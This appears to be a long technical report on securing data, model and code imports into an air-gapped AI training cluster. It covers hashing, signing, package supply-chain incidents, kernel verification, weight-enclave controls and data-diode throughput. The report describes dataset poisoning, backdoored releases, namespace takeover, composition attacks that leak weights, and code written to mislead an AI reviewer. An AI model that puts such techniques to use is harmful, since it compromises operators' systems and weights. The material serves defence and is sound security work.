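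Strict hash checking discards a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, with the images at the same web addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. Even resizing an image changes its hash, so the check would discard 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

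Hashes that a publisher adds after releasing a dataset also can't reveal changes made before the hashing. Nobody had saved the original image files of LAION-400M, so its hashes must come from a later download. By April 2022, five months after the release, about 175 million of its images had changed, according to one measure of similarity. If an attacker had replaced an image before the hashing, the poisoned version would have a valid hash.

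Publishers have made uneven progress since. Three large datasets that came out after the study's first release had no hashes. LAION, the non-profit group behind several of the datasets, went furthest, computing hashes for its LAION-5B dataset in response to the study. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) says it later compared these with 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations and from a researcher's report, which let it remove 2,236 links to suspected abuse images without opening any of them. LAION also says that users who check its MD5 hashes can admit only images it has already checked. However, MD5 is an old function, and an attacker can prepare two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone who buys an expired domain can't match an existing image this way, but someone who planted the original image could later replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash.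 Using SHA-256 instead of MD5 prevents this.

Governments now recommend the same measures. Under joint guidance from the NSA and partner agencies, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, dataset publishers should attach a hash to all raw data, and users should discard any data that fails the hash check. The guidance also recommends that publishers periodically download their own data and check it for changes.

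An isolated training environment cannot follow web addresses, so the operator has to download the images on the low side and should hash them immediately. From then on, the dataset is a fixed set of files. The hashes don't protect against earlier poisoning, such as a malicious Wikipedia edit made minutes before a scheduled snapshot.

### Signing models

A model is usually a folder of files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with old settings and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI therefore recommends signing one manifest for the whole folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest lists each file's path and hash.

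The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) standardised a format for this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains the manifest and a signature over all of it, so the model's own files stay unchanged. A publisher can sign with a company certificate, a simple key pair or Sigstore, a free signing service.

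NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. For example, its signature on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 proves that NVIDIA published that copy, but the user still has to trust that NVIDIA got the right files from Meta. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, project leader Mihai Maruseac said that Kaggle, another site for sharing models, was generating signatures at upload, but that PyTorch and other frameworks did not yet check signatures when loading a model. Dataset signing was still planned, though Maruseac expected it to need few changes because the signing software treats a model as a folder of files.

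A verifier without internet access can check a signed model as follows:

1. Before the first import, staff obtain the publisher's certificate by a separate route and install it on the high side. If the certificate arrived with the model, an attacker could supply both.
2. The model and its signature file cross the boundary together.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the stored certificate and confirms that this signer may supply this model.
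4. It hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. It rejects the model if any file is missing, altered or extra.
5. The loading program repeats the check just before reading the weights into memory, to catch changes made in storage.

At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes, and several processors can share the work. Step 4 also catches the leftover pickle files described in the section on checkpoints, unless the publisher signed those too, in which case the operator still needs the format allowlist.

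Sigstore gives the publisher a short-lived certificate tied to an account, such as a company email address, and records each signature in a public log. OpenSSF recommends it because publishers have no long-term key to lose. The verifier must specify the account and login provider it expects, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. According to the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signature file includes the material needed to check the signature, so an offline verifier can use it if the operator has imported Sigstore's root keys and keeps them up to date. An offline verifier can't consult the live log, so somebody on the low side should watch it for signatures that the publisher didn't make.

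The main drawback of being offline is that news arrives late. If a publisher announces the theft of its key, the high side will go on accepting the key until staff import the announcement. Sonatype suggests carrying signed information about software flaws across the boundary on a regular schedule, and the same deliveries could include notices about keys.

CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a sharing site altering a model. This holds only if the importer refuses unsigned models and knows which signer to expect, because a dishonest site could remove the signature or add its own. A signature also reveals only changes made after signing. Maruseac mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with checkpoints, which is a good reason to sign as soon as training ends. Google recommends adding a signed statement of where the developer trained the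 model and with which script, but warns that neither the statement nor a signature rules out malicious intent.

### When a trusted name changes hands

Many teams identify a model only by its publisher's account name and the model's name. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) used this to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms. They found models that the platforms still offered although the publisher's account no longer existed, registered the abandoned account names and uploaded models with a hidden remote connection. When the platforms deployed those models, they gained access to the machines running them. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for abandoned models and blocks their deployment.

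An attacker's takeover of a model name is harder to notice when the model has been transferred, because users see no interruption. When a company moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the redirection stops and requests for the old name return the attacker's model. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects.

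Imitating a name is even easier. In May 2026 a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and included instructions to run a script that stole passwords from Windows machines. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Those numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious script, several of them named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

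The script fetched its commands from the internet, so it would have failed inside an isolated cluster. But that isolation would not have protected a staff member who first tried the model on an ordinary office computer.

Employees can also mistake an imitation for their own company's account. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case study, describes an attack in which a researcher registered an organisation under a company's name and the company's employees joined it. An allowlist that admits anything from the company's own account is therefore safe only if someone has confirmed who runs that account.

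For a model the operator had already approved, an allowlist of exact hashes would have blocked all of these substitutions, and so would an allowlist of signers if the genuine publisher signed its models. A source allowlist that admits everything from Hugging Face would have blocked none of them.

### Can a list keep up with research?

The usual objection to allowlisting is that it suits items that stay the same, while researchers want new datasets and models every week. The seriousness of this problem depends on what the list contains. Suppose researchers request 40 new items a week and a full review takes four hours per item. Suppose also that 30 of the items are signed releases from publishers the operator has already approved, and that staff need only 15 minutes to confirm the automated checks on each of these.

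An internal mirror is a copy of selected outside repositories, kept on the high side. It can import approved publishers' new releases before anyone asks for them. The last row assumes 100 such releases a week, including the 30 that researchers want. All figures are illustrative.

| Approach | Delay for a new item | Staff time per week | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-file list | Days for all 40 | 160 hours | A reviewer approves a harmful file |
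| Trusted-publisher list | Hours for 30, days for 10 | About 48 hours | An approved publisher is careless, dishonest or hacked |
| Internal mirror of trusted publishers | Usually none for 30, days for 10 | 65 hours, plus upkeep | The same publisher risk, and old versions with known faults stay in use |

The objection holds for exact-file lists that staff write by hand before each import, which would take four full-time reviewers here. It is much weaker when an exact-file list is combined with a publisher list. The system can use the publisher list to decide whether to admit a new item, then record the item's hashes automatically and let the high side load only those exact files. If the publisher later replaces the release, the replacement counts as a new item. After the first admission, this gives the protection of an exact-file list and takes almost no staff time.

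A long production run also needs little flexibility, because its dataset and starting checkpoint stay fixed for weeks or months. The operator can require a full review of both, and accept files from a list of approved publishers on a separate research cluster that holds no valuable weights. Researchers may object if that cluster becomes an inferior copy of the production one, but they would get most new models the same day.

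The ten items from unknown publishers remain a problem. They may include a dataset that turns out to be important, from a student with no track record. A waiting period helps somewhat, because other people may discover an attack first. One week would probably have been enough for the fake Privacy Filter, but not for the six related repositories, which their owner uploaded on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer published its findings. Waiting also does little against a backdoor that nobody is likely to discover.

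The schedule for transfers across the boundary may cause more delay than the allowlist does. Sonatype contrasts programmes that transfer software every week with those that treat each transfer as exceptional and may take three months to deliver a fix. If transfers happen every Friday, a two-day review that starts on Monday adds no delay.

### Intake records

An intake record lists what entered the network, its version, its source and who approved it. Sonatype says that almost no classified environment keeps a durable record of which weights, at which version, entered which network. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but keeping such a record takes little effort compared with the imports themselves.

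For each item, staff should record the publisher's version number, the hashes before and after conversion, and the address and time of download. They should also record the signer, the licence, the checks that ran and their results, the person who requested the item and the official who approved it. A name alone is not enough to identify an item, because publishers replace files under the same name.

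Suppose a publisher announces in June that an attacker has had its signing key since 3 March. Staff search the records for that signer and find two checkpoints imported after that date. They can then find the models that came from those checkpoints only if each training run recorded the hashes of its inputs. Searching the disks for the checkpoints' hashes would miss these models, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. OpenSSF plans to automate this search with GUAC, a tool that stores the links between inputs and models as a graph. After someone marks a dataset as bad, GUAC would list every model that depends on it.

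SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, can store a model's ancestry. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that they document the ancestry without verifying it cryptographically. An entry signed by the system that ran the training would be better evidence, though that system could still sign a false entry.

Someone who smuggles in a bad model may also try to edit the record. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners calls for a signed, append-only record in which no single party can change entries unnoticed. Signing each entry separately would not reveal a deleted entry. Maruseac points out the same weakness in one proposed format for model signatures, where each signed statement is a line of text that anyone could delete. Including the previous entry's hash in each new entry makes a deletion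 visible, because the next entry no longer matches. An administrator could still rebuild the whole chain, so a separate team should keep a copy of the latest hash.

The guidance also recommends checking the stored data's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, staff should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

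## Importing code: packages, compiled kernels and container images

Trust in publishers matters most for software, because the operator intends to run it. A guard can confirm that a program is well formed, for example by checking that the file's header matches its length and that every instruction is legal. But these checks cannot show whether the program is safe to run, because the instructions for deleting a folder are the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a model's weights.

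As with pickle files, no check can determine what every program will do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the halting problem's limit applies to every question about a program's behaviour, except those with the same answer for all programs. People can still prove how a particular program will behave. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that DARPA adapt such proofs to frontier AI systems, so that companies without specialists can use them. However, a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has written one for a whole training framework. Nevo also notes that a leading AI company can have up to billions of lines of code.

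Disarming doesn't work on programs either, because the executable part is what the user wants. In a document, disarming can remove the macros (small programs inside the document) and leave the text and pictures. Staff can strip test files and unneeded features out of a program, which gives an attacker fewer places to hide code, but the rest still has to run.

### Language packages

Most AI software comes from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Many packages there are wheels, which are ZIP archives that an installer unpacks into a folder. Others are source distributions, which the installer must first build, often by running a script from the package. An operator can avoid running these scripts by admitting only wheels, and can use a disposable machine outside to build wheels for the few packages that lack them.

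A wheel runs no script during installation, but it can install a `.pth` file that runs code later. Each time Python starts, it executes any line that begins with "import" in the `.pth` files in its package folder. In October 2026 an attacker used this against LiteLLM, a library for calling more than 100 language models through one interface. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), from the Korean PyTorch user group, describes a 12-byte `.pth` file that loaded a 22-kilobyte program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

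A guard could have blocked that release with a rule against `.pth` files in wheels. The rule would also block setuptools, a harmless package that PyTorch has required, so staff would have to admit its `.pth` file by hash.

Two programs can also interpret the same wheel differently. PyPI added checks after uv, a popular installer, was found to unpack some ZIP archives differently from installers that use Python's standard library. A scanner could therefore inspect one set of files while uv installed another. PyPI now rejects archives that exploit the difference and is phasing out wheels whose internal file list is wrong. It found no evidence that anyone had used the trick there. A guard should make both checks itself, because wheels can also come from other sites.

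Packages depend on other packages, so a single request can bring in a whole tree of them, and an attacker needs to control only one. PyTorch 2.9, released in 2025, required about 25 other packages on a Linux machine with NVIDIA chips. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name `torchtriton`, which PyTorch's test builds normally fetched from PyTorch's own server. Installation software preferred the copy on PyPI, so for five days people who used it to install a test build also got a program that sent their files to an outsider. An internal mirror with only approved packages prevents this kind of substitution.

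Sonatype argues that AI coding assistants have made the problem worse. An assistant recommends packages using outdated information about which ones exist, and it can't distinguish a genuine package from an imitation published last week. Developers used to check package names, in effect, by typing them themselves.

The attacks in 2026 mostly hit genuine packages that people already used. In March attackers obtained a publishing token for LiteLLM and uploaded two malicious versions. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* presents this as a case where the published packages didn't match their source code. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version number and took the latest release. In November attackers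 hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package and published two malicious versions within about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

The October attack on LiteLLM is the most useful case for guard designers, because the project had improved its security after March by moving releases to a separate code repository, replacing long-lived publishing tokens and starting to sign its container images. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that staff had accidentally published in May and never revoked. The attacker used the key to obtain the access token of the account that owned all of LiteLLM's repositories. With that token, the attacker redirected the release system to a different repository, then used one stolen account to start a release and another to approve it. LiteLLM's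 own system built, signed and published the release. The official source code for that version contained no malicious files.

### Compiled kernels

A kernel for an NVIDIA chip goes through several forms before it runs:

1. A programmer writes it in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of an ordinary programming language, or in Triton, a language based on Python.
2. A compiler translates it into PTX, a text format for instructions that NVIDIA documents publicly. No real chip executes PTX directly.
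3. NVIDIA's assembler turns the PTX into device code, the machine code for one generation of chips.
4. The build system packs device code for several generations into one library, often with a copy of the PTX for chips that don't exist yet.
5. When the program runs, the driver picks the device code that fits the chip. If there isn't any, it compiles the PTX on the spot and saves the result in a cache.

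Reviewers can read the source and, with more effort, the PTX, but device code is much harder to read. NVIDIA supplies a tool that lists the instructions in a file but has published only short descriptions of them, so a guard has no full specification to verify the file against. A large library may also contain thousands of kernel variants for different chips, matrix sizes and number formats.

Caches and engine files are worse candidates for import. An engine file is a model that NVIDIA's TensorRT software has optimised for a particular type of chip. By default it works only with the TensorRT version that made it. TensorRT times alternative kernels on the actual chip and keeps the fastest, so two untampered builds of the same model can differ, and a hash mismatch does not prove tampering. Some engine files also contain code for the main processor. The driver discards its own cache after an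 update, and PyTorch's compiler stores part of its cache with pickle. A guard can refuse all these files because the high side can regenerate them from the model and the kernels' source, though this takes some computing time.

Kernels have an advantage over other programs because they can do less. A kernel running on an accelerator can't open a file or a network connection by itself, but it can read and write the memory available to it and return wrong numbers. The mathematical definition of a matrix multiplication is also short, which makes kernels better candidates for formal proof than most software.

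Without a proof, staff can run an imported kernel and a simple reference version on the same inputs and compare the results. This catches ordinary mistakes but not a deliberate trigger. If a kernel misbehaves only when two 32-bit input values match a secret pair, testing all 2^64 possible pairs at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

### Container images

A container image consists of a list of contents, a settings file and a stack of layers. Each layer is an archive of files, usually compressed. The software that starts the container unpacks the layers in order, and a later layer can replace or hide files from an earlier one. The earlier layer still contains the original files, so a password that a developer deletes in a later layer remains in the image.

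A scanner has to open many nested archives to check a container image. The image may arrive as one archive of layers. A layer can hold a saved wheel, the wheel can hold a library, and the library can hold a bundle of device code for several chips. The scanner needs the same limits on nesting depth and total size as a dataset converter, and the guard should reject any image that exceeds them.

An operator can apply transform and verify to a container image's packaging. A converter on the low side unpacks the layers, discards hidden files and writes the rest into a single plain archive. The verifier then checks that each path stays inside the image and that no name occurs twice. It also checks the settings file, which specifies the program to start and can make that program load an extra library. As with other converted files, the publisher's signature no longer matches. Images can also no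 longer share layers, so they take up more storage. The programs inside remain as hard to judge as before.

Importing packages separately and assembling the image on the high side is usually better than importing a finished image, because staff then check each package once, even if 50 images contain it. If they do import a finished image, they should identify it by hash rather than by label. In the October attack, the malicious LiteLLM image carried general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", so people who asked for the stable version received it too.

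A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. Sonatype says that the import checks on classified networks don't establish which components a file contains. An SBOM provides that information, but many SBOM tools read the records of package installers, so they can miss a program that someone copied into an image by hand. Sonatype describes a scan of flight control software that found no problems in the components shipped with the product, but a third of those components had no usable version number, so the scanner couldn't match them to flaws in particular versions. An SBOM also can't reveal malicious code in a correctly listed package.

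The US Defense Department runs Iron Bank, a registry of hardened container images. A contributor submits a build recipe and a list of the outside files it needs, each with its hash. Iron Bank fetches those files first, then builds the image without internet access, starting from an approved base. Scanners look for known flaws and insecure settings, and the contributor must fix or justify the findings. For commercial products, the outside files are often the vendor's finished programs, so Iron Bank controls the rest of the image but the department still relies on the vendor for the programs themselves.

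### Four ways to admit code

The simplest option is to import signed binaries, as phones and office computers do with every system update. The operator needs the publisher's key and a way to check signatures offline. Staff get the version the publisher tested, with little work. The weakness, as the October LiteLLM release shows, is that a signature identifies the system that built a package but not the source code someone gave that system.

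Importing source code and building it on the high side removes the publisher's build system from the supply chain. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds its packages from source on its own machines. An operator who had built LiteLLM from its official source would have avoided the October attack. This approach requires compilers on the high side, engineers who can keep builds working, and someone to read the source.

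Building from source doesn't protect an operator if the source is malicious. In 2024 a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression library, was found to have hidden a backdoor in its test files after about two years of useful work. The script that activated the backdoor was in the source archive for the release but not in the public repository, and some Linux distributions built test versions from that archive. An operator should therefore compare the release archive with the repository. The first compiler also has to be imported as a binary, and a malicious compiler can add a backdoor to everything it builds.

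A build is reproducible if two independent teams can compile the same source with the same tools and get identical files. If the files' hashes match, nobody tampered with the build unless an attacker compromised both teams, their shared tools or the source. The developers of Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser use this method, and Debian has made most of its packages reproducible. In October, a comparison would have exposed the extra files in LiteLLM. Developers have to remove any variation between builds, such as differences in timestamps or file order, and outsiders can't use the method on programs whose source is secret.

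Finally, the operator can run unreviewed code in confinement, with no network connection, access to few files and limited privileges. Web browsers confine the code in web pages, and cloud companies run customers' programs in small virtual machines. Accelerators make confinement harder because the program needs access to a large and complicated driver. Confinement also can't protect anything the program must use. A training framework has to read and change the weights, so a malicious one can corrupt them however well the operator confines it.

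### One PyTorch update

PyTorch (2026) released version 2.15 on 28 October, eight weeks after 2.14. The release adds new kernels for NVIDIA and AMD chips, according to PyTorchKR's *PyTorch 2.15 출시 공지* (2026). It also replaces the default software for communication between NVIDIA chips with a rewritten version, although users can switch back. An operator would want to test that change before a long training run, even with no attacker involved.

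This example assumes that PyTorch 2.15 needs as many packages as PyTorch 2.9 did. PyTorch and its 25 dependencies make 26 packages. About 12 are NVIDIA libraries without public source code, and the other 14 or so include PyTorch, Triton and NVIDIA's open communication library. Each approach starts after staff on the low side have pinned the exact versions and downloaded everything.

| Approach | What crosses the boundary | Steps | What staff still take on trust |
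|---|---|---|---|
| Signed binaries | 26 binary packages | 5: check hashes and signatures, check the archives, transfer, test, release | The publishers and their build systems |
| Build inside | Source for 14 packages, 12 binaries | 6: check hashes and signatures, review source changes, transfer, build, test, release | The compiler, anything the reviewers missed, and NVIDIA for 12 libraries |
| Reproduce and compare | 14 rebuilt packages, 12 binaries | 7: build twice, compare, then the five steps for binaries | The source code, and NVIDIA for 12 libraries |
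| Confinement | 26 binary packages | 3: check hashes, transfer, install in a sealed virtual machine | The virtual machine and the accelerator driver |

The source review takes by far the most time. PyTorchKR's *PyTorch 2.14 출시* (2026) counts 2,995 changes from 487 contributors in version 2.14. If 2.15 is similar and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each change, reading them all takes about 750 hours. PyTorch now publishes a version every two months, so this would occupy more than two full-time reviewers, not counting the other 13 packages. Skipping a version saves testing time but not reading time, because the next version includes the skipped changes. Language models can do much of the reading, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to mislead a model that reviews it.

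Building inside is worthwhile even without a full review, because it protects against a hijacked release system, which was the problem in October. It also lets the operator compile kernels for only the chips in the cluster. NVIDIA's closed libraries are harder to avoid. For those, the operator has to rely on NVIDIA's signature and on tests, but it already trusts NVIDIA for the chips and their drivers.

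### Code next to the weights

The SL5 draft divides the isolated network so that one rule need not cover all code. Separate parts of the network, called Weight Enclaves, hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Under CM-7(5), NIST's control on authorised software, an enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Each program must first pass tests suited to the threat from an attacker with a state's resources and receive a cryptographic signature. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding inside enclaves, so a researcher can't open a session there to try code on the real weights.

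Under SI-7(15), which covers code authentication, an accelerator in an enclave must also check the signature on all code before running it, including individual kernels. This conflicts with PyTorch's compiler, which normally generates unsigned kernels while a program is running. Engineers would have to compile every kernel in advance for the model's exact sizes and have it signed. An automatic signing service could keep up with the number of kernels, but an attacker who controlled it could sign any code.

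Signing individual kernels is not enough either. One approved operation might copy a block of memory, and another might send results to the host computer. An attacker who controls the host could use the first to copy weights to where the second reads results. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The accelerator's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, staff could allow only fused kernels, each of which combines many operations, after verifying that they can't leak data alone or together.

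Fusing operations reduces the number of possible sequences to verify. Fifty separate operations allow about 98 quadrillion sequences of ten, while five fused kernels allow fewer than ten million. The draft leaves open whether either defence is practical for training or for research on a model's internal workings. It also says that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the main processor to verify code, and calls for the accelerator to do this independently.

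The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where researchers and AI models can run code that hasn't been through full human review if it runs in a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. This is mainly intended for automated AI research, in which a model writes and runs experiments. Other software in this part of the network still needs approval, but organisations may weigh security against the speed of development.

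A new PyTorch version could therefore reach confined experiments within a day and the enclaves weeks later. This division works only if the enclaves' software comes from a cleaner source than the experimental machines. If engineers build it on a computer that also runs unreviewed packages, a malicious package can change the software just before somebody signs it. Under another control, SA-20, the draft also offers the option of developing the most critical components in-house and keeping their source code, build scripts and tests.

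### Delay and security updates

The strongest argument against slow imports is that they leave known flaws in place. Once a publisher announces a fix, any attacker can learn about the flaw while the high side still runs the old version. Isolation reduces the danger because outsiders can't connect to the vulnerable program, but they can still put an attack into a dataset or checkpoint that the program will later read. Converting imports to simple formats removes many of these attacks, though probably not all.

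Waiting before importing new releases also protects the operator. PyPI recommends a waiting period and uses three days as its example. In March, PyPI blocked malicious versions of LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes, and those of another package, telnyx, after 3 hours and 42 minutes. In October, a malicious LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour and 45 minutes. A three-day wait would have avoided all of them. But quieter attacks last longer. The backdoored version of xz was available for nearly five weeks before an engineer noticed that remote logins had become slightly slow.

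The usual compromise is a separate fast route for security updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, skip the waiting period for these updates by default. But an attacker can try to get a malicious release onto the fast route, and publishers in a hurry may weaken their own checks. LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from a special account locked to a physical device in its office. Wang reports that the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish bug fixes more often, which let the attacker approve the release with stolen accounts. The owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

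The timing also helped the attacker. PyTorchKR reports that LiteLLM was already giving business customers an early fix for a flaw it planned to disclose on 27 October. Someone who had heard about that fix could easily have mistaken the malicious 21 October release for it.

A fast route should therefore skip the queue and the waiting period but keep the other checks. Staff should open it only when a source other than the publisher's release notes confirms the flaw, and only if the high side runs the affected code. An SBOM helps staff check whether it does. In Sonatype's flight control example, a scan found 47 policy violations in the supporting tools, but the most serious one was in a library used only for tests. Importing a fix for it would have used up a transfer without making the product safer.

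An operator who builds software inside can import a security fix on its own, as a patch to the source of the version already in use. Such a patch often changes fewer than a hundred lines, which two people can read in an hour, whereas a full PyTorch release may include 3,000 unrelated changes. For a closed-source library, staff have to import the vendor's new binary. If they can't check it quickly enough, they can switch off the vulnerable feature or stop importing the type of file that triggers the flaw.

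## Protocol breaks and one-way transfer at training scale

Checks on datasets, checkpoints and code all examine the payload, which is the file the sender wants to deliver. An attacker can also target the network connection that carries it. Guards defend the connection with a protocol break, usually combined with a data diode. Both work well for short messages, but a training cluster may have to import a petabyte. At that size, the operator also needs to know how long the transfer takes, how much data is lost and what the cluster has to send back.

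### What a protocol break stops and what a diode stops

Robbins (2014), in *Secure Delivery of a Payload*, describes a protocol break as two machines standing between the sender and the receiver. For a dataset file, the break works as follows:

1. The low-side machine accepts the sender's connection. To the sender, it looks like the cluster's own storage server.
2. It collects the packets, puts the file back together and ends the connection.
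3. It passes only the file to the high-side machine. The packet headers and connection settings stay behind.
4. The high-side machine opens a new connection to the storage server and delivers the file.

Malformed packets therefore reach only the low-side machine, but Robbins warns that attackers may well break into it. They could then alter files or use it to attack the high-side machine.

Robbins recommends a diode between the two machines when traffic flows only one way. A diode can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Thales' *Elips Secure Diode* describes a component with no electronics, software or power supply. Commercial diodes can cost over $100,000, but *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built from about $70 of network parts, with tape covering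 the receiver's transmit port.

A diode lets data through in only one direction, so an attacker who gets malicious code onto the high side can't receive replies through the diode, steer the code step by step or take stolen data out that way. The diode doesn't block malformed packets travelling in the permitted direction, which is why it needs the protocol break.

Two-way traffic weakens the protocol break because the two machines have to share some details of the protocol, for example to match each answer to its request. Robbins concedes that this removes part of the protection.

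Neither technique checks whether the payload is safe. Story and den Besten cite two formal models from the 1970s that make this limit precise. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, a system's secrets are safe as long as no information can leave, even after an attacker takes the system over. Under the Biba model, a less trusted system can't corrupt a more trusted one as long as it can't send information to it. An import diode meets the secrecy condition if information can't leave the cluster by another route, but it can't meet the integrity condition because its purpose is to let less trusted data in.

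### Sending files without acknowledgements

On an ordinary network, the receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and the sender resends any that go missing. A data diode blocks those acknowledgements, so the sender has to include enough extra data for the receiver to reconstruct missing packets from what arrives.

The sending program splits the file into numbered packets and adds repair packets. Suppose four packets hold the numbers 5, 9, 2 and 7, and a repair packet holds their sum, 23. If the third packet is lost, the receiver subtracts the other three numbers from 23 and gets 2. Real error-correcting codes use more complex arithmetic to repair many losses at once. With 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets, the receiver can rebuild the group from any 128 of the 160.

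But packets tend to be lost in runs. If the sender takes packets from eight groups in turn, a run of 80 lost packets removes only ten from each group. A simpler program can send each block of packets twice, with the copies far enough apart that one run of losses won't affect both. After the transfer, the receiver computes a hash of the file and compares it with the sender's to catch accidental damage. But an attacker who controls the sending machine can send a matching hash for an altered file, so the operator still needs the publisher's signed manifest.

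Story and den Besten measured how well this works on a 1-gigabit-per-second link. They sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) 10,000 times with each setting. The table shows some of their results on Linux. Lidi is a program from the French cybersecurity agency, and pydiode is the researchers' own.

| Program and setting | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| netcat, no protection | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
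| UDPcast, no repair packets | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, 32 repair packets per 128, limited to 750 megabits a second | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, 2% repair data (its default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, everything sent once | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

In tests with a minimal program on Linux, 99.99 per cent of packet losses occurred because the receiving program was too slow to collect the packets, rather than because of the cable. Sending more slowly did not always help. When the program received packets and wrote out the data in a single thread, only 33 per cent of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits a second, compared with over 99 per cent at full speed. Moving the writing to a separate thread mostly solved the problem.

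A dataset of 100 terabytes takes 800,000 such transfers. At lidi's default setting, about 5,700 of them would fail. Sending the whole dataset a second time would leave about 40 missing pieces, if failures are independent. Using 50 per cent repair data sends less data than a second pass and probably works better. But even after 10,000 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be 0.03 per cent, which would leave 240 missing pieces. A text dataset can lose that many without harm, but a single missing piece can make a checkpoint unusable.

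Computers can also crash during long transfers. When Story and den Besten sent data continuously between Mac minis, the operating system crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. The sender can't detect that the receiver has crashed, so it would keep transmitting until somebody on the high side noticed. The operator should number and hash each piece separately so that staff can resume an interrupted transfer instead of restarting it.

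Better error correction can also expose more code to attack. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own code, but the libraries it uses add over 887,000. Its receiving half runs on the high-side machine, so an attacker who has taken over the low-side machine could exploit a flaw in that half through the diode. Pydiode has 1,887 lines and needs only Python's standard library. For a cluster that faces state attackers, a program that staff can read in full may be worth the extra transfer time.

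### Transfer times

At 10 gigabits a second, 100 terabytes takes about 22 hours and a petabyte about nine days. Makers now advertise diodes that run at up to 100 gigabits a second. Owl Cyber Defense's *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) lists AI model training among the uses, although its example moves classified research out to unclassified computers. Patton took orders for a plug-in module, with delivery expected in April 2026. ST Engineering and BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* give lower speeds, and NATO's *Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE CORE 859* is a catalogue entry for another diode. The speeds below are makers' figures, and the times assume the payload fills the link.

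| Maker's stated speed | Maker | 100 terabytes | 1 petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | Owl Cyber Defense (Talon One) | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 10 gigabits a second | BAE Systems, Arbit | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 20 gigabits a second | ST Engineering | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| 25 gigabits a second | Thales | 8.9 hours | 3.7 days |
| 100 gigabits a second | Owl Cyber Defense (Talon Torrent), Patton | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

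Real transfers take longer than 22 hours. Adding 50 per cent repair data increases the time to 33 hours, and the computers on both sides also have to keep up with the link. Owl Cyber Defense (2025) cautions that actual speed depends partly on how efficiently other equipment delivers data to the diode. To fill a link of 100 gigabits a second, storage on the low side has to supply 12.5 gigabytes a second, which would take about 50 ordinary hard disks reading at once. Story and den Besten point out that commercial vendors publish no data on how reliably their diodes deliver.

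Several diodes can run in parallel, so ten links of 10 gigabits a second also carry a petabyte in 22 hours. The link therefore isn't a serious obstacle for most imports. The exception is data that grows when the operator converts it. The million hours of video that became 670 petabytes of full bitmaps would take 17 years to transfer at 10 gigabits a second.

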